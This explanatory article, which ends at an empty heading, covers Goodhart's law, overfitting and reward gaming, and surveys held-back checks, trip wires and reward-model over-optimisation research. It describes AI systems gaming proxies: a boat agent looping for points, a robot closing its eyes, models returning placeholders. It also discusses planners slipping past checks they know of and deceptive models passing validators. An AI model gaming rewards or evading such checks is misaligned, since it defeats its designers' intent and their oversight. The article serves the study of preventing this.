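# Goodhart's law and validation checks: what a failed check reveals, and why hand-written checks cannot fully prevent reward gaming

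## What do Goodhart's law and overfitting have in common?

Goodhart's law says that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people optimise the measure. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British monetary economist, and began as a joke. Social scientists apply it to exam results and performance targets, and artificial intelligence researchers apply it to the scores they train their systems to maximise. In statistics and machine learning, a model overfits when it matches the peculiarities of its training data and therefore does badly on new data. In both cases, someone optimises a proxy for what they want, and past some point further optimisation stops helping. The standard defence against overfitting in machine learning is to keep some data out of training and check the result against it. Whether a similar defence could work for goals depends on how similar the two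 problems are.

### Where the law comes from

Around 1970 the Bank of England asked Goodhart to find out whether incomes and interest rates predicted how much money people in Britain would hold. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the statistics suggested they did, both for narrow money and for a broader measure that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred the broad measure as its gauge, and it used his work as one argument for dropping direct controls on bank credit. Banks then competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could, arguably, profit by taking out a loan and depositing it straight back. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew much faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. The relation Goodhart had estimated for it broke down within a couple of years, while the one for narrow money held. He saw the same pattern in most developed countries,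 where the definition of money that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had picked.

Goodhart expressed this at a conference in Sydney in 1975, in what he later called a "jocular footnote". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his claim that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is put on it "for control purposes". The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is looser because it applies to any score used as a target, whereas Goodhart was describing a correlation that a government relies on.

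### True goals, proxy goals and a burning boat

The true goal is what the designers of a system want, whether or not they can write it down. The proxy goal is the written or learned stand-in that the system optimises. *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopaedia-style article on AI alignment from Arbital, gives the example of IBM, which once paid its programmers by the line of code. The true goal was useful software, and the proxy was the number of lines. Paying by the line gives programmers an incentive to write longer programs, so the line count becomes a worse measure of productivity than it was before.

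Reward gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when an AI system scores well on its proxy in a way that its designers did not want. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries things and training strengthens whatever earns reward. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course, but OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal aim of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.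 DeepMind (2020) explains that points along the way can make a task easier to learn, but here they changed which strategy was best.

(It doesn't always go like this. An agent that maximises its score in the Atari game Breakout just gets very good at Breakout, because the game is too small to contain a perverse way of winning.)

Gillen's *Detect Goodhart and shut down* gives an example, lightly adapted here, of a household robot whose owner asks for coffee. Its designers wrote the goal as "in five minutes, the user has hot coffee on the desk." The robot searches through possible plans and carries out the one with the best score. It could satisfy the goal by boiling the kettle, taking a full mug from a visitor's hand, or paying a courier whatever it takes to arrive in time. The owner also wants a quiet house and doesn't want the robot to steal from visitors or overspend. The owner would say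 so if asked, but the proxy includes none of this.

### Why the highest score brings a large error with it

Write V for the true value of a plan and U for its score on the proxy. Then

U = V + X,

where X is the error, the amount by which the proxy flatters the plan (or undersells it, if X is negative). Suppose that the designers have been careful, so that X averages zero over all plans and has nothing to do with V. It is tempting to conclude that the errors will wash out. They would, for a plan picked at random. But the robot picks the plan with the highest U, and a plan can get a high U from a high V or from a high X, so the winner usually has a good deal of both.

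If V and X both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances σ²(V) and σ²(X), the expected true value of a plan that scores u is

E[V | U = u] = u × σ²(V) / (σ²(V) + σ²(X)).

When the plans' true values and the errors in their scores have equal variances, half of any high score is error, on average. If both standard deviations are 1 and the robot compares 100 plans, the best score will average about 3.5, of which roughly 1.8 is real. If it compares 10,000 plans, the best score rises to about 5.4 and the real part to about 2.7. The chosen plan is better, but its score overstates its value by more.

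In auctions, a version of this is called the winner's curse. If every bidder makes an unbiased guess at what an item is worth, the winner probably guessed too high. The optimiser's curse is the same effect in a decision-maker who estimates the value of many options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The effect is strongest when some estimates are less reliable than others, because the highest estimate then tends to be one of the least reliable. Arbital gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Although every estimate is unbiased, picking the highest one selects a −$20 option about nine times in ten, usually with an estimate of around $100.

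This does not show that optimisation does harm, because in the bell-curve case the real part kept growing and the plan with the highest score remained the best bet. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of heavy optimisation depends critically on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. Errors on a bell curve are almost never enormous. If the error has a long tail, a few plans have gigantic errors and fill the top of the ranking, so a high rank is little evidence of true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is merely useless for the true goal, and strong when it makes things worse.

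### The four variants

Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail and illustrates each with an example about height and basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant later analyzed these failures in more detail.

- Regressional: selecting for the proxy also selects for the error. A random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best one, who in Garrabrant's example stands 6′3″.
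- Extremal: at extreme values of the proxy, the relation seen in ordinary cases no longer holds. The tallest man on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: proxy and goal go together, but pushing up the one does nothing for the other. Somebody who wants to be taller, and has noticed that good players tend to be tall, will not grow by practising basketball.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims manipulates the proxy. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

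The arithmetic in the last few paragraphs describes the regressional kind. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable, since selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error. It is also the mildest kind, and the reply *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* denies that it is Goodhart's law at all. The boat looks more like the extremal kind. Among human players, a high score presumably did go with racing well, but the agent reached a part of the game where it didn't.

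### Overfitting, with a kettle

Someone measures how long a kettle takes to boil one, two, four and five cups of water, and gets 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 4.5 minutes. The kettle actually takes one minute per cup, so each measurement is off by half a minute. Two people then try to find a formula for the boiling time t, given the number of cups c.

The first draws the best straight line, t = c, which misses each of the four readings by half a minute. The second allows a curve and finds t = 3c − c²/3 − 13/6, which fits the data better because it passes through all four readings exactly. Then they time three cups, which neither of them had used, and get three minutes. The line predicts this correctly, but the curve is off by 50 seconds because it was fitted to the timing errors as well as the kettle's behaviour.

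The curve predicts half a minute for eight cups. Anyone who used it to find the most hot water in the least time would choose something like eight cups, because the formula is so badly wrong there. The overfitted model becomes the proxy, and searching for the best prediction leads to the model's worst error. For this reason, Garrabrant counts many cases of overfitting as extremal cases of Goodhart's law.

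Machine learning practitioners guard against overfitting by dividing their data into three sets. They fit the model to the training set. They keep the validation set out of training and use it to compare candidate models, choose settings and decide when to stop, typically when the validation error starts to rise while the training error is still falling. They use the test set only once, after making all their decisions. They need this third set because part of the best validation score is luck, so the winner's curse applies to choosing a model by that score too.

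### The parallel, and where it breaks

Training a model usually goes through the same stages as optimising a proxy. At first, the model improves on both the training data and new cases. Once it has learned what the two have in common, its performance on new cases levels off. With more training, that performance often declines while the training score keeps rising. If the training score is the proxy goal and performance on new cases is the true goal, this decline is the strong version of Goodhart's law. Very large neural networks are a partial exception, because they can often fit every training example and still do well on new ones. The optimiser's curse explains why the gap between score and reality widens, but that gap can widen while the true goal is still improving. The decline needs a further cause, such as the kettle formula giving nonsense results at eight cups.

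The parallel also explains why holding data back works. Garrabrant points out that if two proxies have independent errors, one can optimise the first and use the second to estimate the true value accurately. Data set aside for testing serve as the second proxy. The three-cup reading was useful because its error was independent of the errors that the curve had fitted.

Goodhart's law and overfitting differ in two ways that matter for anyone who wants to check goals in this way. The first is that a data set does not react. A stopwatch reading stays the same whatever formula someone later fits to it, and choosing an algorithm for its results on some test inputs doesn't change how it performs on them. The borrowers who redeposited their loans did react, to the interest rates that competing banks now offered, and Garrabrant thinks adversarial Goodhart is the main mechanism behind the original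 law. He includes in the same category an AI system that does what people want while it is too weak to take over. He thinks keeping the measure secret may work against human adversaries, but probably not against superintelligent ones.

The other difference concerns sampling. Suppose a model labels 1,000 new photographs, drawn at random from the same source as its training set, and gets 100 wrong. Its error rate on further photographs from that source is then about 10 percent, give or take two percentage points. Nobody has to anticipate what might go wrong, because a random sample includes odd cases about as often as they occur in the source.

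Gillen lists nine requirements for the coffee robot, including that there should be no loud noises in the next five minutes, that the number of people in the house should stay the same, and that the robot should use the kettle in the kitchen and the coffee in the cupboard. These are not a random sample from any population of requirements, so we can't use a plan's success on all nine to estimate how it would do on a tenth. If the person writing the requirements overlooks a danger, it may well be missing from both the goal and the check. Holding requirements back for a check is also difficult in practice. A large data set contains more examples than the model needs, so its owner can hold some back, but a goal such as "hot coffee on the desk in five minutes" has nothing to spare. Gillen suggests describing the wanted outcome in so many overlapping ways that some of the descriptions can be left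 out of the goal and used as a check.

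## How can a held-back check show that a goal is being optimised too hard?

Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, described a validation set for goals in *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (January 2025). He had not seen the idea anywhere else, and he posted it partly because he thought it probably had fatal flaws. The method applies to a system that plans before it acts, using a world model to predict what a plan would lead to and an optimiser to search for a plan whose predicted results satisfy the goal. The procedure has four steps.

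1. The designers describe what they want in many overlapping ways, until they have more requirements than the system should need.
2. They put some of the requirements into the goal and hold the rest back.
3. The system produces a plan for the goal alone.
4. Before anybody carries out the plan, the designers use the world model to predict whether it would also meet the held-back requirements.

If the plan passes, it has met requirements it wasn't optimised to meet, which is a good sign. If it fails, the goal as written is unsafe. Gillen calls the check a warning flag for over-optimisation but says it isn't foolproof.

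The first step takes most of the work. In Gillen's longer example, an AI system has to copy a strawberry down to its cells but not its molecules. To get enough requirements, he describes the outcome, the sort of plan that should lead to it, and the consequences that should follow. He then takes some requirements from each description for the check.

| What the requirement describes | In the goal | Held back |
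|---|---|---|
| The outcome | How the copy looks from various angles; the rough chemical make-up of every 0.01 mm³; no difference to the world outside the room, compared with the system doing nothing | The number, types and positions of the cells |
| The plan | Little use of energy, thinking time or materials; a resemblance to normal plans | No tiny machines that can copy themselves |
| The consequences | The results of experiments comparing the two strawberries | No effect on quantities outside the room, such as world population, or the biomass within 100 km after 50 and 5,000 days |

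The held-back requirements look redundant, and they are supposed to. A plan that really made no difference to the world outside the room would leave the biomass alone too. If a plan satisfies the first requirement and fails the second, it has found a gap between the words "no difference" as the designers encoded them and what they meant. (All this assumes that someone can translate such statements into the terms of the system's world model. Gillen sets that difficulty aside, and says that nobody quite knows how to do it.)

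### Coffee, with the noise held back

Suppose the designers of the coffee robot put the coffee in the goal and hold back the owner's wish for a quiet house as a check. The robot ranks its plans by the probability that the coffee arrives in time. Boiling the kettle gives 97 percent, but also having two motorcycle couriers race each other to the house raises this to 99.9 percent, so the robot chooses that plan. The world model predicts engines in the drive and hammering on the door, so the plan fails the noise check before anyone orders the couriers.

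Making coffee is normally quiet, so a loud plan suggests that the search has found a kind of plan the designers did not anticipate, and it may have worse problems than noise. In this case the couriers are also expensive, and the noise check stopped the overspending even though neither the goal nor the check mentioned money.

Now suppose the designers put the noise limit in the goal instead of holding it back as a check. The robot discards the motorcycles and hires two cyclists, who come in quietly but leave the owner with a large bill. Because the robot searched for a quiet plan, the plan's quietness is no longer a sign that it is sensible in other ways.

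Designers therefore have to choose whether to include each requirement in the goal or hold it back as a check. Including it guarantees one thing they want, if they wrote it correctly. Holding it back gives up that guarantee, but the check can then reveal problems they never thought to list. Gillen's solution is to hold back only requirements that the goal should already imply, so that, as far as anyone can tell, the goal would be safe without them.

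A single check catches only plans that have the symptom it tests for. If the robot waits until a visitor leaves the room and then takes the visitor's mug, it makes no noise, so a check for noise would miss it.

### Why a pass counts only if nobody aimed at it

Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a theory gets more support from facts it predicted than from facts it was built to fit, which they call accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and adds that the next flip will be heads. Another announces the same 100 results before the first flip and gets the first 99 right. Both theories now fit the evidence equally well, but almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last flip,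 because getting 99 flips right in advance suggests a reliable method, whereas anyone can recite results after seeing them.

In the coffee case, the goal corresponds to the method, and the last flip corresponds to everything the owner cares about that nobody wrote down. If a plan turns out to be quiet without having been chosen for quietness, that is some evidence that the goal leads to sensible plans. Quietness is weaker evidence when the plan was chosen for it, because that is more like a method reciting flips it has already been given.

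The philosopher Ronald Giere went further and argued that facts used to build a theory can't support it at all, because they "had no chance of refuting" it. Colin Howson replied that a theory's content is fixed, so a given fact either refutes it or doesn't, whatever its author had in mind. He gave the example of an urn holding black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Someone draws many tickets, replacing each one, finds that 60 percent are black, and concludes that about 60 percent of the urn's tickets are black. They built this hypothesis from the data, and the data support it very well.

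Howson is right about the urn, but there the hypothesis has only one adjustable number and a great many draws to pin it down. For Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, this is what matters. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when nothing guards against overfitting. A planner that searches an enormous number of plans for the best match to a short goal has very little to guard it, so it resembles the curve fitted to four kettle readings more than it resembles the urn. (The general dispute continues. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, makes a case for the other side.)

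Howson's point still applies to the noise itself. An owner who cared only about coffee and quiet would do best to put both in the goal. But the owner could then no longer use the noise to infer how everything else was going.

A pass can also lose its value even when the noise limit is kept out of the goal. Gillen thinks the main flaw in the simple version is that it fails when the planner knows its plan will be checked. The robot's goal is coffee on the desk, and a rejected plan delivers no coffee, so a capable planner will look for a way past the check. His remedy is to plan with a world model in which the plan is carried out unchecked. He considers this feasible, since people and game-playing programs routinely simulate the choices of others, but he admits that the scheme depends on it. The second half of his proposal, in which the agent itself aims to shut down if its plan fails, depends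 on this remedy too. Designers can also spoil the check themselves by reworking the goal until a plan passes.

### How much ten passes are worth

Call a goal sound if the plan that scores best on it is one the designers would be happy with, and flawed if it isn't. Suppose that they hold back ten requirements. A plan made for a sound goal meets each of them with probability 0.99, and a plan made for a flawed goal meets each with probability 0.8. Suppose also that the ten results are independent, and that before the check the goal is as likely to be sound as flawed. These numbers are invented, but they show how the evidence adds up. If the plan passes everything,

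P(sound | ten passes) = 0.99¹⁰ / (0.99¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰) = 0.904 / (0.904 + 0.107) ≈ 0.89.

The first pass raises the probability that the goal is sound only from 50 to 55 percent, because a flawed goal also produces a plan that passes most of the time. Ten passes out of ten raise it to about 89 percent. A failure is far more informative, since it is twenty times as likely under a flawed goal as under a sound one. With nine passes and one failure, the probability that the goal is flawed is 75 percent. With eight passes and two failures, it is almost 99 percent.

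How much a pass shows depends heavily on the starting odds. If only one goal in ten is sound, a full pass raises the probability that a goal is sound to just 48 percent. If the planner has optimised for the check, so that flawed goals pass as often as sound ones, ten passes leave that probability unchanged.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. If the ten requirements are ten wordings of the same one, they pass or fail together, and all ten give the same 55 percent as the first alone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, so it closes its eyes. Any number of further checks would also pass if they all relied on the robot's camera. Amodei and colleagues suggest that several rewards combined may be harder to game than one, but they warn that some bad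 behaviour could affect all of them together.

Gillen's check has a weak point of this kind, because the world model that guided the search also predicts whether the plan will pass. If the model wrongly predicts that motorcycles are quiet, the motorcycle plan passes the noise check. A microphone would avoid the shared error, but it could only measure the noise after the couriers had arrived.

### Gaming or cleverness?

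Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *Detect Goodhart and shut down* that people will want AI systems to find clever solutions they hadn't thought of themselves. He saw no principled difference between finding such a solution and gaming the goal, since both have the same structure and we choose the label by whether we like the result. Anything that systematically blocks gaming will therefore also block clever solutions. Byrnes called this loss of usefulness in exchange for safety an alignment tax, and allowed that it might be acceptable in some situations.

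Gillen answered that gaming a goal is structurally different from meeting it cleverly. A plan games the goal when it exploits a difference between the goal as written and what the designers want. Recognising this requires information about what they want, and the held-back requirements provide some. A clever plan that gives the designers everything they want will pass unless the check includes constraints they don't care about.

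Designers cannot tell from a plan alone whether it is gaming. Sending two couriers by different routes is sensible when a hospital is waiting for blood, but absurd for a cup of coffee. Byrnes was right about that. But the happiness or unhappiness he mentioned is information about the true goal, and designers can sometimes write part of it down in advance. The distinction between gaming and sensible planning is therefore real, but designers can use it only for what they have written down.

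A third commenter suggested that the scheme was meant as a failsafe in case the goal is wrong and nobody has noticed, not as a way to get good behaviour from an incomplete goal. Byrnes then set out five cases.

- The specification is complete and correct. There is no problem to solve.
- People see and understand the AI's plans before it carries them out. Again, there is no problem to solve.
- People add a requirement because they expect a solution to look that way, although they don't want it for its own sake. This rules out unexpected solutions.
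- People add several requirements that are redundant with one another, as far as they can tell. This does no harm and is good conservative design.
- People split the requirements into Group A, which the AI uses to design its plan, and Group B, which triggers a shutdown when a plan violates it. Every item in Group B looks redundant given Group A. Byrnes thought this even better, provided that a shutdown leads to some response from the institution, such as firing whoever wrote Group A.

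He thought the proposal was mostly a case of Groups A and B, which he approved of, but that some requirements only described what a solution was expected to look like. Gillen agreed that there were perhaps too many of these, but added that an expectation about a plan is sometimes also a desire about how to do the task. For example, he both expects and wants coffee-making to be quiet. If the first plan for making coffee is very noisy, he argued, something has gone horribly wrong with the goal.

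His requirements about the kitchen kettle and the coffee in the cupboard are harder to defend in this way. Suppose the owner filled a thermos with coffee an hour ago and forgot about it, and the robot finds it and pours a cup. The owner would be delighted, but the plan fails both requirements, just as taking the visitor's mug does. The two requirements are good at detecting that something unusual is happening, but they can't distinguish taking the visitor's mug from using the thermos. A requirement that nobody in the house should lose anything would distinguish them.

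In the calculation above, a sound goal fails at least one of the ten requirements, and so raises a false alarm, about 10 percent of the time. Adding two expectations, each of which a sound goal's plan meets only 70 percent of the time, raises that rate to 56 percent. Designers will probably stop taking a check seriously if it rejects more than half of their good plans.

The designers can tell the two apart by imagining a plan that breaks the requirement but otherwise goes well. If the owner wouldn't mind, the requirement is only an expectation. This doesn't rule out firm expectations about what should not happen. The third commenter pointed out that someone can look forward to a surprising solution and still be confident that writing a program won't involve covering the world outside the room with copies of it. People don't want that to happen, however clever the plan is.

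A plan can also fail a held-back check because the system is incompetent. Another commenter reported that Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, was asked to collect wood in the video game Minecraft and took it from somebody's house. A held-back requirement that the house stay standing would have caught this. Gillen thought the model's limited ability or limited view of the game was a more likely cause than an optimiser exploiting its instructions. The commenter replied that both could be true, since an instruction to leave the house alone might have prevented the damage. A failed check is a useful warning in either case, but it doesn't identify the cause.

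### The shuttle's software and its seals

Byrnes compared Groups A and B to the way NASA tested the Space Shuttle's software. Richard Feynman, a physicist who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, described the method in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986). The shuttle's computers ran more than 250,000 lines of code and controlled the whole ascent automatically. The developers checked each new line, then each module, then larger and larger parts, until they had tested the complete system, which they treated as a finished product.

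A separate verification group then took what Feynman calls an "adversary attitude" and tested the software as a customer would. Everyone regarded an error found here as very serious and studied its origin to prevent a recurrence. There had been only about six in the program's whole history. The guiding principle was that verification was "merely a test" of the software's safety, not a part of it. Because developers did not rely on the verifiers to catch their mistakes, even six errors were alarming. If they had, the test would have become one more stage of production, and failures would have been routine.

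The programmers knew that the verifiers would test their work, which presumably made them more careful. Gillen worries about a planner with the same knowledge, but the programmers also wanted the shuttle to fly safely, which is what the verifiers were testing for, while the coffee robot's goal includes only coffee.

Feynman contrasts the software with the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The seals were not designed to erode, but on earlier flights hot gas had eroded some of them. The erosion had reached a third of a seal's radius, and in an experiment a seal had failed only when cut through a full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, there is no safety factor, because the design has already failed. The officials measured the erosion accurately, but they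 took it as reassurance when it was a warning.

### Trip wires

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed trip wires, which are plausible weaknesses that designers deliberately leave in a system. An agent could exploit them, but wouldn't if its values were right. The designers monitor these weaknesses and stop the agent as soon as it uses one. For the coffee robot, they might leave a visitor's full mug unattended in the hall. Amodei and colleagues claimed only that trip wires might reduce the risk of reward gaming or at least help diagnose it. A sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it, while causing harm that is harder to notice.

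They also considered preventing an agent from learning how its reward is produced, which they said could be described as "cross-validation for agents". (Cross-validation tests a model on parts of the data left out of its training.) Gillen's requirement that the planner should not know about the check is similar, although he wants to hide the check rather than the reward.

A simpler trip wire needs no second measurement. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) suggests shutting a system down if its score is far higher than expected, on the assumption that it has escaped its test environment and is changing the score directly. This might catch crude tampering, but it would probably have missed OpenAI's boat, which beat human players by only about 20 percent. A brilliant, legitimate solution would also trigger it, which is the problem Byrnes raised.

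Logging a second measurement is already ordinary engineering advice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical introduction to the field, recommends recording real task metrics separately from the training reward. In one of its examples, a drone rewarded for covering users hovers near them while its battery drains to a dangerous level. The reward would look excellent, but an engineer who also plotted the battery level would see it falling.

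In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) built trip wires for language models that learn to follow instructions. During training, simple programs and a second language model together check each answer. A model asked for a blog title in double angle brackets can satisfy a program that looks only for the brackets by returning the word "title" inside them. Guo and colleagues wrote trap instructions designed to elicit such shortcuts, and rules to recognise four forms of them: copied placeholders, lists with dummy entries, pointless repetition and copied section markers. Their hack rate is the share of trap instructions on which the model's answer matches at least one of these rules.

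Guo and colleagues kept the traps out of the reward because models can learn to exploit a diagnostic once training optimises it. They then added a safeguard to the reward, in which a language model judges whether each answer does what the user wanted. The hack rate fell from 14.53 to 7.60 percent. Since training never rewarded the models for avoiding the traps, this fall is better evidence of a real improvement than a higher reward would have been. But the researchers wrote the rules for four kinds of shortcut they had already observed, so a model that discovered a fifth kind could still have a hack rate of zero.

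## How well do warning flags work when a learned reward is optimised?

Guo and colleagues could write their traps by hand because they already knew which shortcuts their models took. When the proxy goal is a trained model's score, nobody knows in advance where that model's errors are. This is usually the case in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's score is the proxy goal, and what people prefer is the true goal.

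A useful warning flag would go up at about the time further optimisation stops improving the answers. To test a flag, researchers need to know when that happens, but asking people to judge thousands of answers at every stage of training is expensive.

### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing the people with another model. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the truth, and used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back 10 percent of the pairs and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model as often as they liked to check whether the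 answers were actually improving.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the optimised distribution of answers has moved from the original one. If π₀(y) is the original probability of an answer y and π(y) is its probability after optimisation, the divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers drawn from π. Suppose that someone throws away all but the top 1 percent of answers. Each remaining answer is now 100 times as likely as before, so the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Best-of-n does something close to keeping the top 1/n of answers, and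 its divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed a simple curve for each method. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score over the unoptimised model, the curves are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy model and the amount of data behind it. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the damage builds up. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n goes like this:

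| d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers compared (n) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Somebody who picks the best of 22,000 answers does no better than somebody who picks the best of six, and at 24 million the whole gain has gone. On the best-of-n curve, the gain always reaches zero at twice the d of the peak. On the reinforcement learning curve it reaches zero at e ≈ 2.7 times the d of the peak, so the decline is more gradual. (The second formula can't be right for very small d, where its slope is infinite, as the researchers point out.)

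They chose these formulas by trying several, which would normally be a reason to distrust them. But they settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it accurately predicted the results when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

The bell-curve model of proxy error can't explain these results. Gao and colleagues note that if selecting for this kind of noise were the only effect, the gold score would never fall. It did fall, so either the errors didn't follow a bell curve or optimisation was doing something worse than selecting for noise.

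### Why the reward model's validation loss raises no flag

The reward model's validation set is 10,000 pairs of answers held out from its training. The loss on these pairs, which measures how badly the reward model predicts the gold model's choices, shows whether it has overfitted its training data. But this loss is little help in deciding when to stop optimising against the reward model. The language model wrote the validation answers before optimisation began, so the loss is the same whether the developers then pick the best of two answers or the best of 60,000.

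Suppose the reward model is excellent, except that it gives an enormous score to one bad type of answer, which the unoptimised model produces once in every 10,000 answers. About two of the 20,000 answers in the 10,000 validation pairs will be of this type, so the average loss barely changes. Best-of-n sampling draws at least one such answer on about 1.5 percent of prompts at n = 147, almost 10 percent at n = 1,000, and 99.8 percent at n = 60,000. Since the bad answer outscores all the others whenever it is drawn, the system optimised at n = 60,000 gives it to nearly every user.

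The validation loss is still useful for comparing reward models, and a high loss is a good reason not to start optimising against one. Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of how much of that loss was due to model size or the amount of data, and they found what they call weak evidence for this. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance on the held-back pairs, and optimising against them achieved correspondingly little.

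### When the gap between the scores is a warning

One remedy is to evaluate the answers that optimisation produces and compare their proxy score with an independent score. A gap between the two opens long before any harm is done. With the invented constants used earlier, and assuming for simplicity that the proxy score equals d, the gap is 0.25d². At d = 1 the proxy score has risen by 1 and the independent score by 0.75. At d = 2, where the independent score peaks, the proxy score has risen by 2 and the independent score by 1. Stopping at the first sign of a gap would therefore give up most of the benefit. A better signal is that the independent score has stopped rising while the proxy score continues to rise.

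If independent scores are too expensive to collect regularly, developers can set a limit on the KL divergence in advance. OpenAI reported that in the settings it had studied, such as summarising text, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Gao and colleagues found that the limit was about the same for language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. This is rather surprising, since one might expect the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner.

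The limit does not carry over from one optimisation method to another, though. Reinforcement learning uses up far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, because some of the changes it makes have nothing to do with the reward. A small, well-aimed change could also do a lot of damage at a low divergence. Many developers subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward during training, but in these experiments the penalty did no more for the gold score than stopping early would have done. (The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.)

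A follow-up from September 2026 relates the limit to the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their theory imagines possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the proxy learns from M comparisons, the optimiser has a budget of K nats, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, then the average true gain is at most

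σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The formula takes a minimum because either K or M can be the limiting factor. When K is small, the optimiser can't move far enough to use what the proxy has learned. When M is small, moving further doesn't help because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are good. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM), and that increasing it faster risks over-optimisation.

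They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy without label noise, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation. A curve based on plain log M explained 99.0 percent, so this is not strong evidence for the square root. On either curve, the score improves slowly with more data. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 would raise it by less than 3 percent.

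This helps with planning, but a budget fixed in advance can't detect anything. It is also hard to calculate, because nobody knows p for a real system and the main fits describe the peak's height, not its location.

### Asking other reward models

In 2023 Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suggested getting the independent score from other reward models. Developers would train several "validators" on the same human judgements as the main reward model, but with different random starting points, architectures or sizes. They would optimise the language model against the main reward model only. If most of the validators (or, under a stricter rule, any one of them) then gave its output a low score, the developers would reject the output and restart, or go back to an earlier version of the model.

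Models trained on the same judgements should give similar scores to ordinary answers, because the judgements cover those answers. On strange answers, each model's score depends on accidents of its training. An optimiser that has found a weakness in the main model has probably found one of these accidents, which the validators are unlikely to share. The scheme also needs no new human labels.

Millidge saw that it fails to the extent that the validators make the same mistakes as the main model. The earlier bell-curve example, in which the best of 100 plans scored about 3.5 and half of that was error, gives an idea of how much this matters. If the validators' errors have a correlation of ρ with the main model's, a validator will on average score the same plan at

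1.75 + 1.75ρ.

With ρ = 0, the validator's average score is the true value, and the gap between the models equals the whole error. With ρ = 0.8, the average score is 3.15 and the gap is only 0.35, so four-fifths of the error stays hidden. Adding validators doesn't help, because the average of a hundred of them would still be 3.15.

Millidge's remedy is to vary the data, architecture and starting points. Different starting points should remove the accidental errors, but not errors in the human judgements. If the people who compared the answers tended to prefer long, confident ones, every model trained on their choices will learn to score length and confidence highly, and none of the validators will flag a language model that has learned to ramble. Only new judgements from people asked to look for this would reveal the problem.

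Validators have two further weaknesses that do not depend on correlation. Each rejection gives the language model information about them, so they become less effective with use. A deceptive model that behaves well under examination and differently afterwards would also pass them.

Developers could instead average the validators into the reward, creating a reward model ensemble, which makes the proxy harder to game. But they face the same choice as with the coffee robot's noise limit, because a model that is part of the reward can no longer serve as an independent check on it.

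### Stopping by geometry

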